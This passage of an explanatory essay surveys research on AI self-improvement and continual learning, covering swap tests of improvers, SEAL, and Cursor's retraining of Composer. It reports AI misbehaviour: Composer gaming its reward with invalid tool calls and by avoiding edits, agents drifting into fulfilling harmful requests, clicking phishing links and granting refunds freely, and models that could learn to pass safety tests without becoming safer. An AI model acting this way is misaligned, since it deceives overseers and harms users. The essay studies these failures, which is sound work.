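One concerns luck. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes to an agent, and none of them makes any real difference. Each score still varies by chance, and the loop keeps a change whenever its score beats the best so far. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the original, the next has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

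$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest-scoring of 100 agents will therefore look about 10 points better than the original, on average, even if none of them is better. An audit on new tasks would show an average gain of zero.

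Real loops usually reuse the same tasks, so some of the luck affects every version alike and the illusion may be smaller. It still occurs, though. When the developers of Athanor, a system that automates post-training research, re-tested 23 of its best candidates, the first score was above the average of the later ones in 19 cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a stricter acceptance rule, called REUSE, which compares each candidate with the current system on the same tasks and calculates how easily chance could explain the candidate's wins. It also divides one allowance for error among all the comparisons a run might need, and shows the part of the system that proposes changes only whether each change was accepted or rejected. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing methods were false improvements, and REUSE reduced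 this to zero in the same experiments.

New tasks are not enough if the auditing grader makes the same mistakes as the development grader. Let $b(s)$ be the amount by which the development grader overrates system $s$, and $\rho$ the fraction of that error which the auditor shares. On average the audit overstates the true gain by

$$\rho\,\big[\,b(s_{\text{final}}) - b(s_{\text{start}})\,\big]$$

If the development grader overrated the original system by 2 points and the final system by 12, an auditor that shares half of each error will overstate the improvement by 5 points. In an experiment by Chenyu Zhou, a model learned from its own judgments of its answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same wrong answers.

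The remaining proposition, about improvers that depend entirely on the rest of the system, holds even when every score is accurate. For example, two agents, A and B, might both score zero, but A is very hard to improve and B needs one obvious repair, so any improver would add 10 points to A and 80 to B. If the early improver happened to work on A and the later one on B, the later one would look eight times as good. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because gains may shrink as an agent nears full marks even while its improver is getting better. Repeating the run doesn't help, because each improver will always work on the agent from its own stage of the run.

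### The swap test

The most direct remedy is to make an improver work on a system that it did not meet in the original run. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a coding agent rises from 30% to 50% on new tasks over a long run. To find out whether its improver got better as well, a tester would do the following:

1. Keep a copy of the original agent and of the improver as it was at the start.
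2. Take the improver as it stands at the end of the run.
3. Give each improver an identical copy of the 30% agent and the same budget of computing time, model calls and attempts.
4. Audit the two agents that result.
5. Repeat the comparison several times, to see how much the results vary by chance.

Suppose the old improver brings the agent to 38% and the new one brings it to 39%, and results typically vary by about 2 points between repeats. Both fall short of 50% because the tester gave them fewer resources than the full run had. The product improved by 20 points, but the improver did not measurably improve. It may still have improved a little, since three repeats on each side give a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference, which is too large to reliably detect a real one-point gain. The tester would need about 32 repeats on each side to reduce the standard error to half a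 point.

The tester also has to decide what the improvers may do with their budgets. Han and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. One gives both improvers the same data and measures how well they use it. The other lets each improver collect its own data, so it also measures how well they choose it. They recommend repeating the comparison from several starting systems. Both improvers must start from identical systems each time, and agents A and B show that systems with equal scores may not be identical.

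If one set of weights serves as both agent and improver, the tester can have the old and new models each try to improve a copy of the old one. The new model is then working on a model other than itself, so the test measures its skill at improving AI systems without settling whether the result counts as *self*-improvement. For safety, that skill is probably more useful to know about.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a swap test, which it calls an "ignition test". The test compared two versions of AIDE, an agent that carries out research tasks: the version people had designed and the best version from a 50-step run of automated improvement. Each tried to improve the same starting agent in three separate runs of 50 steps. The two sides finished at 0.780 and 0.782, so the newer version had not become obviously worse at improving an agent, but the researchers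 reported the result as inconclusive.

In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a positive result for MetaRSI, a system that improves a language model by changing its training data, harness and weights. After each round, MetaRSI also revises its own policy for choosing and making these changes. The researchers ran one round on an open 35-billion-parameter model, then made two copies of the resulting model. On the same budget, the original policy raised one copy's average score across four programming, science and mathematics benchmarks by 4.9 points, while the revised policy raised the other's by 7.2 points.

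Tan and colleagues describe the longer-run effect as compounding, which in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's sense requires the improver's advantage to grow. After five rounds, the version that kept revising its policy had gained 26.2 points, compared with 20.7 for the version that did not. But between the second round and the fifth, the gain per round fell from 7.2 points to 1.4 with revisions and from 4.9 to 0.7 without, so the advantage in each round shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7. The later rounds look like the toy model with diminishing returns, although they are not swap tests, because by then the two policies were working on different systems.

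### How often researchers run the comparison

To see how common such evidence is, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract. They found 114 studies that ran and evaluated an improvement loop. In 90 of these, the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving.

Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose any change. Only 22% audited two or more reruns of the whole loop, and 73% either reported a single run or did not say how many they did. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 made some comparison related to the claim, and the new process did better in 22, which may partly reflect what people choose to publish. Only four gave an earlier and a later improver identical starting systems and matched budgets. Three more used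 identical starting systems but did not state that the budgets matched. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it was frozen.

One of the four comes close to the case of a single model in two roles. Lee and colleagues compared a language model with its next generation as optimisers of a workflow, and the newer generation did better. However, the study's gains came from scores given by other models, and its results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

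An AI assistant did most of the first reading for the census, so the researchers checked its work. A person who could not see the assistant's answers coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. The assistant had credited too many studies with proper product testing. Among the 22 sampled studies that called their systems recursively self-improving, 45% had properly separate test tasks, compared with 60% in the census as a whole. Only 14% had audited reruns, so the check also found a shortage of reruns, though 22 studies is a small sample. A separate coder, also working blind, classified the comparisons between improvers.

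The census counts what researchers reported, so a missing test doesn't show that an improver failed to improve. The search also missed papers that study the same mechanisms under other names. Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied the same criteria to 20 well-known works on self-improvement, most of them from outside the search. Eight claimed to have produced a better improver, and one had compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points.

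### The Self-Taught Optimizer

That one also counts among the four, and it is the oldest of them. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program that sends a piece of code to GPT-4, requests better versions and returns whichever scores highest. They then gave this improver its own code to improve. The score of an improver $I$ was the average quality of the solutions it produced on a set of practice tasks $D$:

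$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a starting solution, $u$ measures the quality of a solution, and $L$ is the language model. The practice task was to find the hidden rule behind the labels on ten-bit strings when some labels were wrong. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use search methods such as keeping several promising attempts and building on the best. Averaged over five runs, the rewritten improvers did better on new instances of the task. The improvers got worse when GPT-3.5 or the open model Mixtral replaced GPT-4.

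The researchers then gave the original improver and a rewritten one the same starting solutions to five problems that had not been used in the rewriting. The rewritten improver scored higher on all five. On a standard logic puzzle it reached 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original, but on a problem about assigning facilities to locations it reached 22.1%, compared with 20.6%.

This is good evidence that a program can make itself better at improving other programs. Because GPT-4's weights did not change, Zelikman and colleagues do not call the system full recursive self-improvement. They also warn that a program that is better at improving puzzle solutions is not necessarily better at improving itself, and the five new problems tested only the first ability.

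### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The self-rewriting coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* started as a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. At each of 80 steps, the system picked a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent received records of its own failures and a proposal for one new feature, which it built into a copy of itself. Useful changes included an editing tool that replaces a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and selects the best.

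The best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gap between 38.0% and 30.7% is about what one would expect from choosing the best of many noisy scores. Most of the gain is still real, since an agent developed on SWE-bench alone scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

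Two control runs tested which parts of the method mattered. In one, the original agent did all the rewriting, no matter how good its descendants became. Scores rose early, then levelled off well below the full system's. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest version, so one bad change made every later step harder.

The frozen-rewriter control shows that letting the rewriter change helps over a whole run, but not that a later agent is a better rewriter than the first, because the two runs soon produced different agents to rewrite. For that claim, *Darwin Gödel Machine* relies on the assumption that better coders are better at modifying themselves. Later work on a similar system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

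### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* tries to avoid that assumption, which makes sense only when the agent's task is itself coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Darwin Gödel Machine*, identify another limitation of the earlier system. Its agent could not edit the handwritten procedure that turned the agent's failures into instructions for what to change.

A hyperagent is a single program that contains two agents. The *task agent* does the work, and the *meta agent* rewrites the program, including its own code. The weights of the underlying models stay fixed, as do the rules for scoring agents and picking parents from the archive.

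Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the system for 100 steps on two jobs at once. It had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and write reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated robot learns to move. The table gives median scores on test tasks over five runs.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
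| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros in paper review exaggerate the contrast. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning to write answers the scoring program could read. The hyperagents' advantage over the version that people had adapted by hand to these two jobs is not statistically significant. Still, they roughly matched that version and did far better than the system whose meta agent could not change.

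The researchers then tested how well the meta agents could improve task agents in a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. They chose the best of these on separate validation problems and measured how much it improved on the starting score. The median gain was 0.0 for the original meta agents and 0.630 for hyperagents from the paper and robot runs.

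Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count this as a swap test, because the task agent had moved to the new field along with the meta agent. A version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026, after their search had closed, reports results for the two separately. The experienced meta agent still gained 0.620 when it started from the original task agent. An experienced task agent paired with the original meta agent gained only 0.100, though with a very wide margin of error. The two meta agents now start from the same task agent and take the same number of steps, and the experienced one does much better. The starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so some of the experienced meta agent's skill may consist of fixing the format first. The experienced meta agents had also given themselves more general aids, such as a record of which changes had worked and notes for later versions.

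The same experiment is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants AI to learn tasks without becoming better at self-improvement. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had become fairly good at reviewing papers and designing rewards, but when they were used to improve agents for mathematics grading, the gain was 0.0, no higher than with agents that had no such experience. The handwritten procedure probably held them back too, since people had to adapt it to each field. The result also may not apply to the models that AI companies train, because these agents had frozen weights and did work unlike programming, which the companies' models practise a great deal.

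Evidence of compounding is much weaker. When the meta agents could keep changing, after 200 further steps on mathematics grading, experienced hyperagents scored 0.640 and new ones scored 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The experienced hyperagents started faster, but the new ones nearly caught up. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

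### Degree, scope and timing

These experiments can detect a better improver, but they only measure the size of the gain, so someone still has to decide how large a gain is too large. MetaRSI's revised policy was better by 2.3 points. A rule against any gain would forbid that one, as well as gains too small for any practical experiment to confirm. A single Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so a swap test with three runs of that length on each side would need about twelve weeks of total run time.

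The answer also holds only for the starting systems, budgets and tasks in the test. The Self-Taught Optimizer's rewritten improver was 54 points better than the original on one problem and 1.5 points better on another, and the method worked with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5. A general-purpose model could help improve many kinds of system, but a tester can sample only a few. A gain of zero also would not show that the product is safe, because an improver that never gets better at improving can keep producing more capable systems.

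Finally, a swap test needs the later improver, so nobody can run it until the learning is done. To prevent improver gains, a developer would have to test after each round and go back to an earlier version if the test showed a gain. When the changes are edits to code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the developer may be able to remove some edits and keep others. If training has changed a model's weights, going back also discards what the model learned about its task.

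## Learning after deployment

A developer who decides when training happens can test the system between rounds. Such testing is harder once the system is in use and learns from its work. *Learning after deployment*, also called continual learning, is a change in the system's weights or harness that comes from real work and lasts after that work is over.

Discussions of continual learning often confuse three separate properties: how long a change lasts, how many copies of the system share it, and who directs it. If a user corrects a chatbot, the correction may last only until the conversation ends and affect nobody else. If the company trains its next version on the correction, the change may last for months and reach every user, though the user who made the correction intended neither. An agent may also save a note without being told to, and if no other copy reads the note, the learning is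 self-directed but not shared.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort learning systems by where the change is kept: in the context, in an external store, or in the system's own parameters, such as its weights. They write $z_{s,t}$ for the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, and describe its answers to an input $x$ by the probability distribution

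$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

The state of a frozen system is always $z_{0,0}$, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. For a system that learns, the distribution also depends on the history of the copy that answers. A developer can update each user's copy separately or make all the updates in one central model.

### Learning within one conversation

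Although in-context learning leaves the weights alone, it can imitate an ordinary learning algorithm, as von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Suppose the input contains $N$ examples, each a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, and the network has to predict the $y$ that goes with a new $x$. A standard training algorithm could start with a linear rule $w = 0$ and take one step of size $\eta$ in the direction that most reduces the squared error. The new rule and its prediction would be

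$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad w_1 \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

A simplified version of attention, the operation that language models use to combine information across a text, can compute the same sum. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one to get $x_i \cdot x$, then adds up the earlier answers, weighted by these products. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, $w_1$ is 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. The network has found the rule "double it" without any change to its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small networks on such problems, and the networks behaved almost exactly like the algorithm.

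Those networks were trained only on such problems, and Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubted that the result applies to models trained on ordinary text. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, they found that the order of the examples affected a LLaMA model's in-context learning much more than it affected gradient descent. Others questioned whether models learn anything new from the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy barely fell on many classification tasks. The examples may mostly have shown the models which familiar task to do. But in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, and the largest models followed them even though they contradicted what the models had learned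 in training. Small models mostly didn't. Large models can therefore learn a new rule from their input, even if nobody has established which algorithm they use.

*Test-time training*, by contrast, temporarily changes the weights. The system briefly trains the model on the examples in its input, often adding variations such as rotated or flipped copies of a puzzle, and discards the changes after the model answers. An observer who watched only the weights would detect this learning but miss what a model learns during a conversation, although neither lasts.

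### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to design lasting updates to itself. Their method, SEAL, works as follows when the model has to memorise a passage:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a *self-edit*, in this case a list of the passage's implications.
2. An ordinary training procedure fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit.
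3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system trains the model to write more self-edits like those that led to the best scores.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with one passage at a time and with 200 passages in a single training run.

| What the model trained on | One passage (% correct) | 200 passages (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
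| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and its own implications, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and its own implications, after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of SEAL, the small model wrote slightly better study material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 did. In a second experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model chose the data variations and training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before SEAL. A configuration designed by people reached 100%, but the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that this kind of training could solve.

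SEAL contains both kinds of learning that a safety rule would try to separate. Memorising a passage is task-specific. Learning to write better self-edits improves part of the process the model uses to improve itself, although people ran that stage beforehand with their own training algorithm. The same weights store the passage and write the self-edits, though Zweiger and colleagues mention that a separate teacher model could write the edits instead.

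Researchers choose what a self-edit may contain. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that rewrites the software around the model. SEAL and this follow-up study allow only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

SEAL isn't yet a practical way for a deployed model to learn. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and the method needs questions with known answers for each passage. When the model learned a series of passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. In the MIT News article *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, Zweiger said that fully deployed models of this kind were "still far off".

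### Retraining on users' work

Companies can get much of the same effect by retraining often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates its model Composer as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version on a set of benchmarks and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. For an earlier model, which suggests code as the user types, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather data from it. Cursor reports that this training led the model to make 21% fewer suggestions,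 with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Composer also learned things its developers did not want. The training system used to throw away examples with invalid tool requests, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, which is plausible for tricks that annoy users. The argument is less reassuring for behaviour that users like but shouldn't, such as flattery.

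The leading laboratories were more cautious in the public record for 2026. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes continual learning at scale as a future development for frontier models, whose weights stay fixed between releases. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise report that memory features are widely used, while weight changes after deployment are a subject of research.

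But it is hard to tell how frequent releases must be before they amount to continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how far present methods can go, concludes that releases would be functionally the same as continual learning if the interval between them shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from their definition because a developer has to decide on each one. At Cursor's pace, that decision depends mostly on whether the benchmark scores have dropped.

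### Whether fixed weights mean no learning

The Oxford essay does not count memory as continual learning. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it looks the name up, and its weights do not change. The essay makes this distinction because someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, also doubted that notes can replace learning. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written instructions to the next student, who has to play from those alone. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. He had seen a similar problem in Anthropic's coding agent, which sometimes undid an improvement after summarizing its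 session, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* disagrees, treating such failures as a sign that models have been bad at writing and using notes, which training can fix. It predicts that long contexts and good documentation will substitute for weight updates in most practical work. The newsletter Interconnects, replying to Patel, similarly called continual learning a systems problem that better context management could largely solve.

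Mitchell's definition supports the second view because it requires only that performance improve with experience and does not mention weights. An agent that handles a customer's accounts better in June than in January has learned, wherever it stores the lessons. Fixed weights make some of that learning easier to inspect and undo, but they don't guarantee that the system still behaves as it did at release.

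### The pooling argument

Even if each copy of a model learns only its own job, the copies together might learn a great deal more. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that he did not picture superintelligence as a finished mind that can already do every job. He compared it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel, who had made a similar argument in his essay that June, replied that this could lead to an intelligence explosion without any self-improvement in software:

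1. Copies of one model go to work in different jobs, and each learns its own.
2. The company merges what the copies have learned into a single model.
3. The merged model can do every job in the economy, which no person can, because people cannot merge their minds.

Patel concluded that such a model would "functionally" be superintelligent, even though its learning algorithm had never changed.

If the argument is right, a rule that allows only task-specific learning could be followed to the letter and still fail. Let $T_i$ be the tasks in the job of copy $i$. An inspector could visit any copy and find it learning only $T_i$, which its employer fixed in advance. But the merged model has learned

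$$T_1 \cup T_2 \cup \dots \cup T_n$$

and this set grows with every new customer. Nobody fixed it in advance, so the learning of the whole is open-ended in the ordinary sense although the learning of every part is task-specific. Drexler's services presented an inspector with a similar problem, but they had to work on AI development to produce it. Here the copies could be doing payroll and litigation.

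A company would first have to merge the lessons without losing them. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues started from a model with weights $\theta_0$, trained separate copies to reach weights $\theta_i$, and added up the changes:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

where $\alpha$ scales the total. This works surprisingly well for a few tasks, but the changes can conflict. If one job raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the sum leaves that weight where it began, and both lessons suffer. Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, reduced such conflicts by dropping small changes and settling on one direction for each weight, but their merged models still did worse than a model trained on all the tasks together.

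The company could instead collect the copies' records and train one model on all of them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a similar idea that the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel. Specialised agents would do their jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. SEAL's results give a rough idea of how much learning would be lost. It gained 14.3 points over the untrained model when trained on one passage at a time and 11.1 when trained on 200 together, or about three quarters as much. This comparison favours pooling a little, because the pooled run used five self-edits for each passage. Pooling records from real jobs may also lose more, because two employers may want opposite things from the same kind of employee, whereas facts from unrelated passages rarely contradict each other. Many customers,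 such as rival law firms, would also object to a shared model learning from their work.

It is also unclear how much of what a model learns in one job is useful in others. Patel's December essay gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, when the slide has been prepared her laboratory's way. He thinks most jobs consist largely of such local knowledge. A model that merged the lessons of a thousand laboratories might still have to learn the next laboratory's habits from the beginning. This objection weakens Patel's conclusion but does not refute it, because a model could cover every job just by accumulating the lessons of each. To get better at jobs nobody had taught it, a model would need to transfer what it had learned elsewhere. The experiments with games and code found that such transfer does occur, but unevenly.

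Pooling becomes a form of self-improvement if it includes lessons from the copies that work at AI companies, because the merged model then gets better at building its successor. Patel presents pooling as something that could happen even if AI never became superhuman at AI research, but AI research is also a job, and AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents. A company could leave those copies out of the pool. It would be harder to leave out all the other customers who write and debug software, because their feedback is the most useful for training.

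Sutskever expected rapid economic growth from such learners but did not expect one model to do everything. He thought competition would lead companies to specialise, because it would be expensive to catch up with a firm that had already spent heavily on becoming excellent at, for example, litigation. When Patel objected that one company could put a copy in every job, Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said his strong intuition was that events would go differently. Specialisation could explain why several companies would share the market, but not why merging would fail within a single company.

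Patel himself does not expect the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead of its rivals. He thinks continual learning will arrive in stages, rivals will copy each stage, and learning as good as a person's may take another five to ten years. The argument also assumes better methods than exist now, since models learn slowly from individual experience and lose some of what they learned in merging. It is therefore better evidence of how a rule could fail in future than of what current systems do.

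### Testing a system that keeps changing

Safety testing before release assumes that people will use the same system that evaluators tested. The Oxford essay describes an imaginary coding assistant that breaks this assumption by learning from its users. Evaluators find that it refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to refusals, many of them security professionals with good reasons. Because training rewards the assistant for satisfying users, it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. The evaluators' report accurately describes the model they tested, but not the one now in use.

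Testing again after every update would solve this in principle. But at Cursor's fastest pace, a four-week outside review would finish more than 130 versions behind. If each user's copy learns separately, each copy is a different system to test. According to the Oxford essay, a model that learns from all its interactions may also learn from the tests, and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

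Developers now usually apply safety training late, after the model has acquired its abilities, so little happens afterwards to undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that learning after deployment removes it. The essay also warns that goals could spread between copies of a model through shared memory or shared updates. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that only Anthropic, in its report on Claude Mythos, had discussed this kind of spread when releasing a particular model.

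Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the path a system may take as well as its starting point. Before release, testers would put copies through many simulated histories to estimate how often ordinary use leads to a dangerous state and how easily an attacker could steer a copy there. An attacker might, for example, send a long series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually change what the system refuses. After release, monitors would try to forecast how each copy will change. The researchers acknowledge that these forecasts may run into the same obstacles as forecasts of other dynamical systems, such as the weather.

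Another approach is to limit the drift. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) requires a measure of a model's safety to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of its starting value as the model learns a series of tasks. The measure tests whether the model remains safe after small shifts to its weights in several directions. Running this test constantly would take too much computation, so the paper filters the training examples instead. In a Qwen model, training on examples with strong effects on the weights left its safety fragile, while examples with moderate effects left it about as robust as before. This could help a developer who sees all the training data in advance, but a system that learns from live users has less control over its training data.

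### Drift in agents that learn from their work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of experiments on whether learning makes agents less safe when nobody is trying to corrupt them. Some of the agents changed their weights, and others changed only their stored experience, tools or workflow.

Models from *Absolute Zero*, which had trained themselves on programming puzzles, became less safe on every benchmark the researchers used, although the puzzles contained nothing overtly harmful. Tests every 10 steps of a 200-step run showed a gradual decline. In one model, additional safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. These models had started as base models without a developer's usual safety training, so they may have had less safe behaviour to lose than a commercial product, and may have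 lost it more easily. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, changed more visibly. It avoided phishing sites before its self-training but clicked on them afterwards.

Agents with fixed weights drifted too. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Another system searched for the best way to arrange several model calls on coding tasks. Shao and colleagues then asked both systems for harmful code and tried adding a short warning to their prompts.

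| | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with stored strategies: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with stored strategies: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generated three answers and chose the best. This looked harmless, but the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was the most dangerous one when the request was harmful. The coding agent's result is harder to interpret, because a long block of programming advice in the prompt might weaken refusals whether or not the agent learned that advice from experience.

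Drift can also be sudden. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved consistently for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began offering refunds freely, and its safety score had collapsed by round 60. Each check used only ten test questions, but the logs also record the agent adopting the new rule. A monthly test could easily have missed the change.

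In a larger set of cases, Shao and colleagues wrote the past experiences themselves and included misleading shortcuts that had earned good ratings. Leading models followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the stored experience. This figure measures how easily experience can corrupt an agent. It doesn't estimate how often that will happen, because the researchers designed the cases to mislead. Telling the models to treat memories as references instead of rules reduced the average rate of following the shortcut from 71.8% to 51.4%.

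Two papers from 2026 describe similar changes in groups of agents. *Agent Drift* attributes them to a feedback loop in which agents read what they and others wrote earlier, and calls this "implicit self-modification" because no weights change. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* reports that agents at first refused dangerous requests but later helped with them, describing the work as academic exploration. It argues that such decline is inevitable in a closed group, by analogy with the increase of entropy in an isolated system. The analogy is loose, and even if it held, it would not cover agents that people regularly correct.

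## External memory added to a fixed model

To let an agent learn from its work without drifting as its weights change, a developer could freeze the model and let the agent learn only by writing to an external store. The model would then stay the same, and any new ability the agent gained would depend on files that people can open. This would permit task-specific learning and rule out self-improvement if the files held only lessons about the agent's job, but an external store is not inherently limited to such lessons.

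### What a store can hold

An agent with external memory goes through a cycle:

1. After a task, it writes an entry about what happened or what it learned.
2. The system stores the entry, often with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the entries that seem most relevant.
4. The model works on the task with those entries in its context.

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, write the cycle as two equations:

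$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th problem, $M_i$ is the memory at that point, and $\tilde{y}_i$ is the answer. The generator, Gen, solves the problem given the memory, and the curator, Cur, then revises the memory. One language model with fixed weights serves as both.

The curator reads the memory it revises, so a note about which lessons are worth keeping can change the improver without changing any weights. Under the object test, freezing the model therefore does not rule out self-improvement.

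A store can contain facts (a filing deadline), past cases (the full record of a repair), strategies ("reproduce the bug before editing anything"), working code, and instructions for learning, such as a note on how to take notes. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes cases, which preserve events almost as they happened, from strategies and skills, which abstract from them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how agents generalise from stored episodes to facts and use them to refine procedures, so a store that begins with only cases may later contain facts and procedures too.

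### A fixed model can run any program

An external store can expand what a fixed model is able to compute, as well as hold information for it. A language model that reads a limited amount of text and always gives the same answer to the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. There are many computations such a machine cannot perform. Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that adding a memory the model can read and write removes this limit.

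In Schuurmans's construction, the memory is a dictionary of named strings. One entry, called "op", holds the next instruction. A program fetches the instruction, fills in any values it refers to, and sends it to the model as a prompt. The model's reply assigns new values to entries, usually including "op", and the program copies them into the dictionary. The loop repeats until "op" contains "halt". Schuurmans kept the program too simple to carry out the computation by itself.

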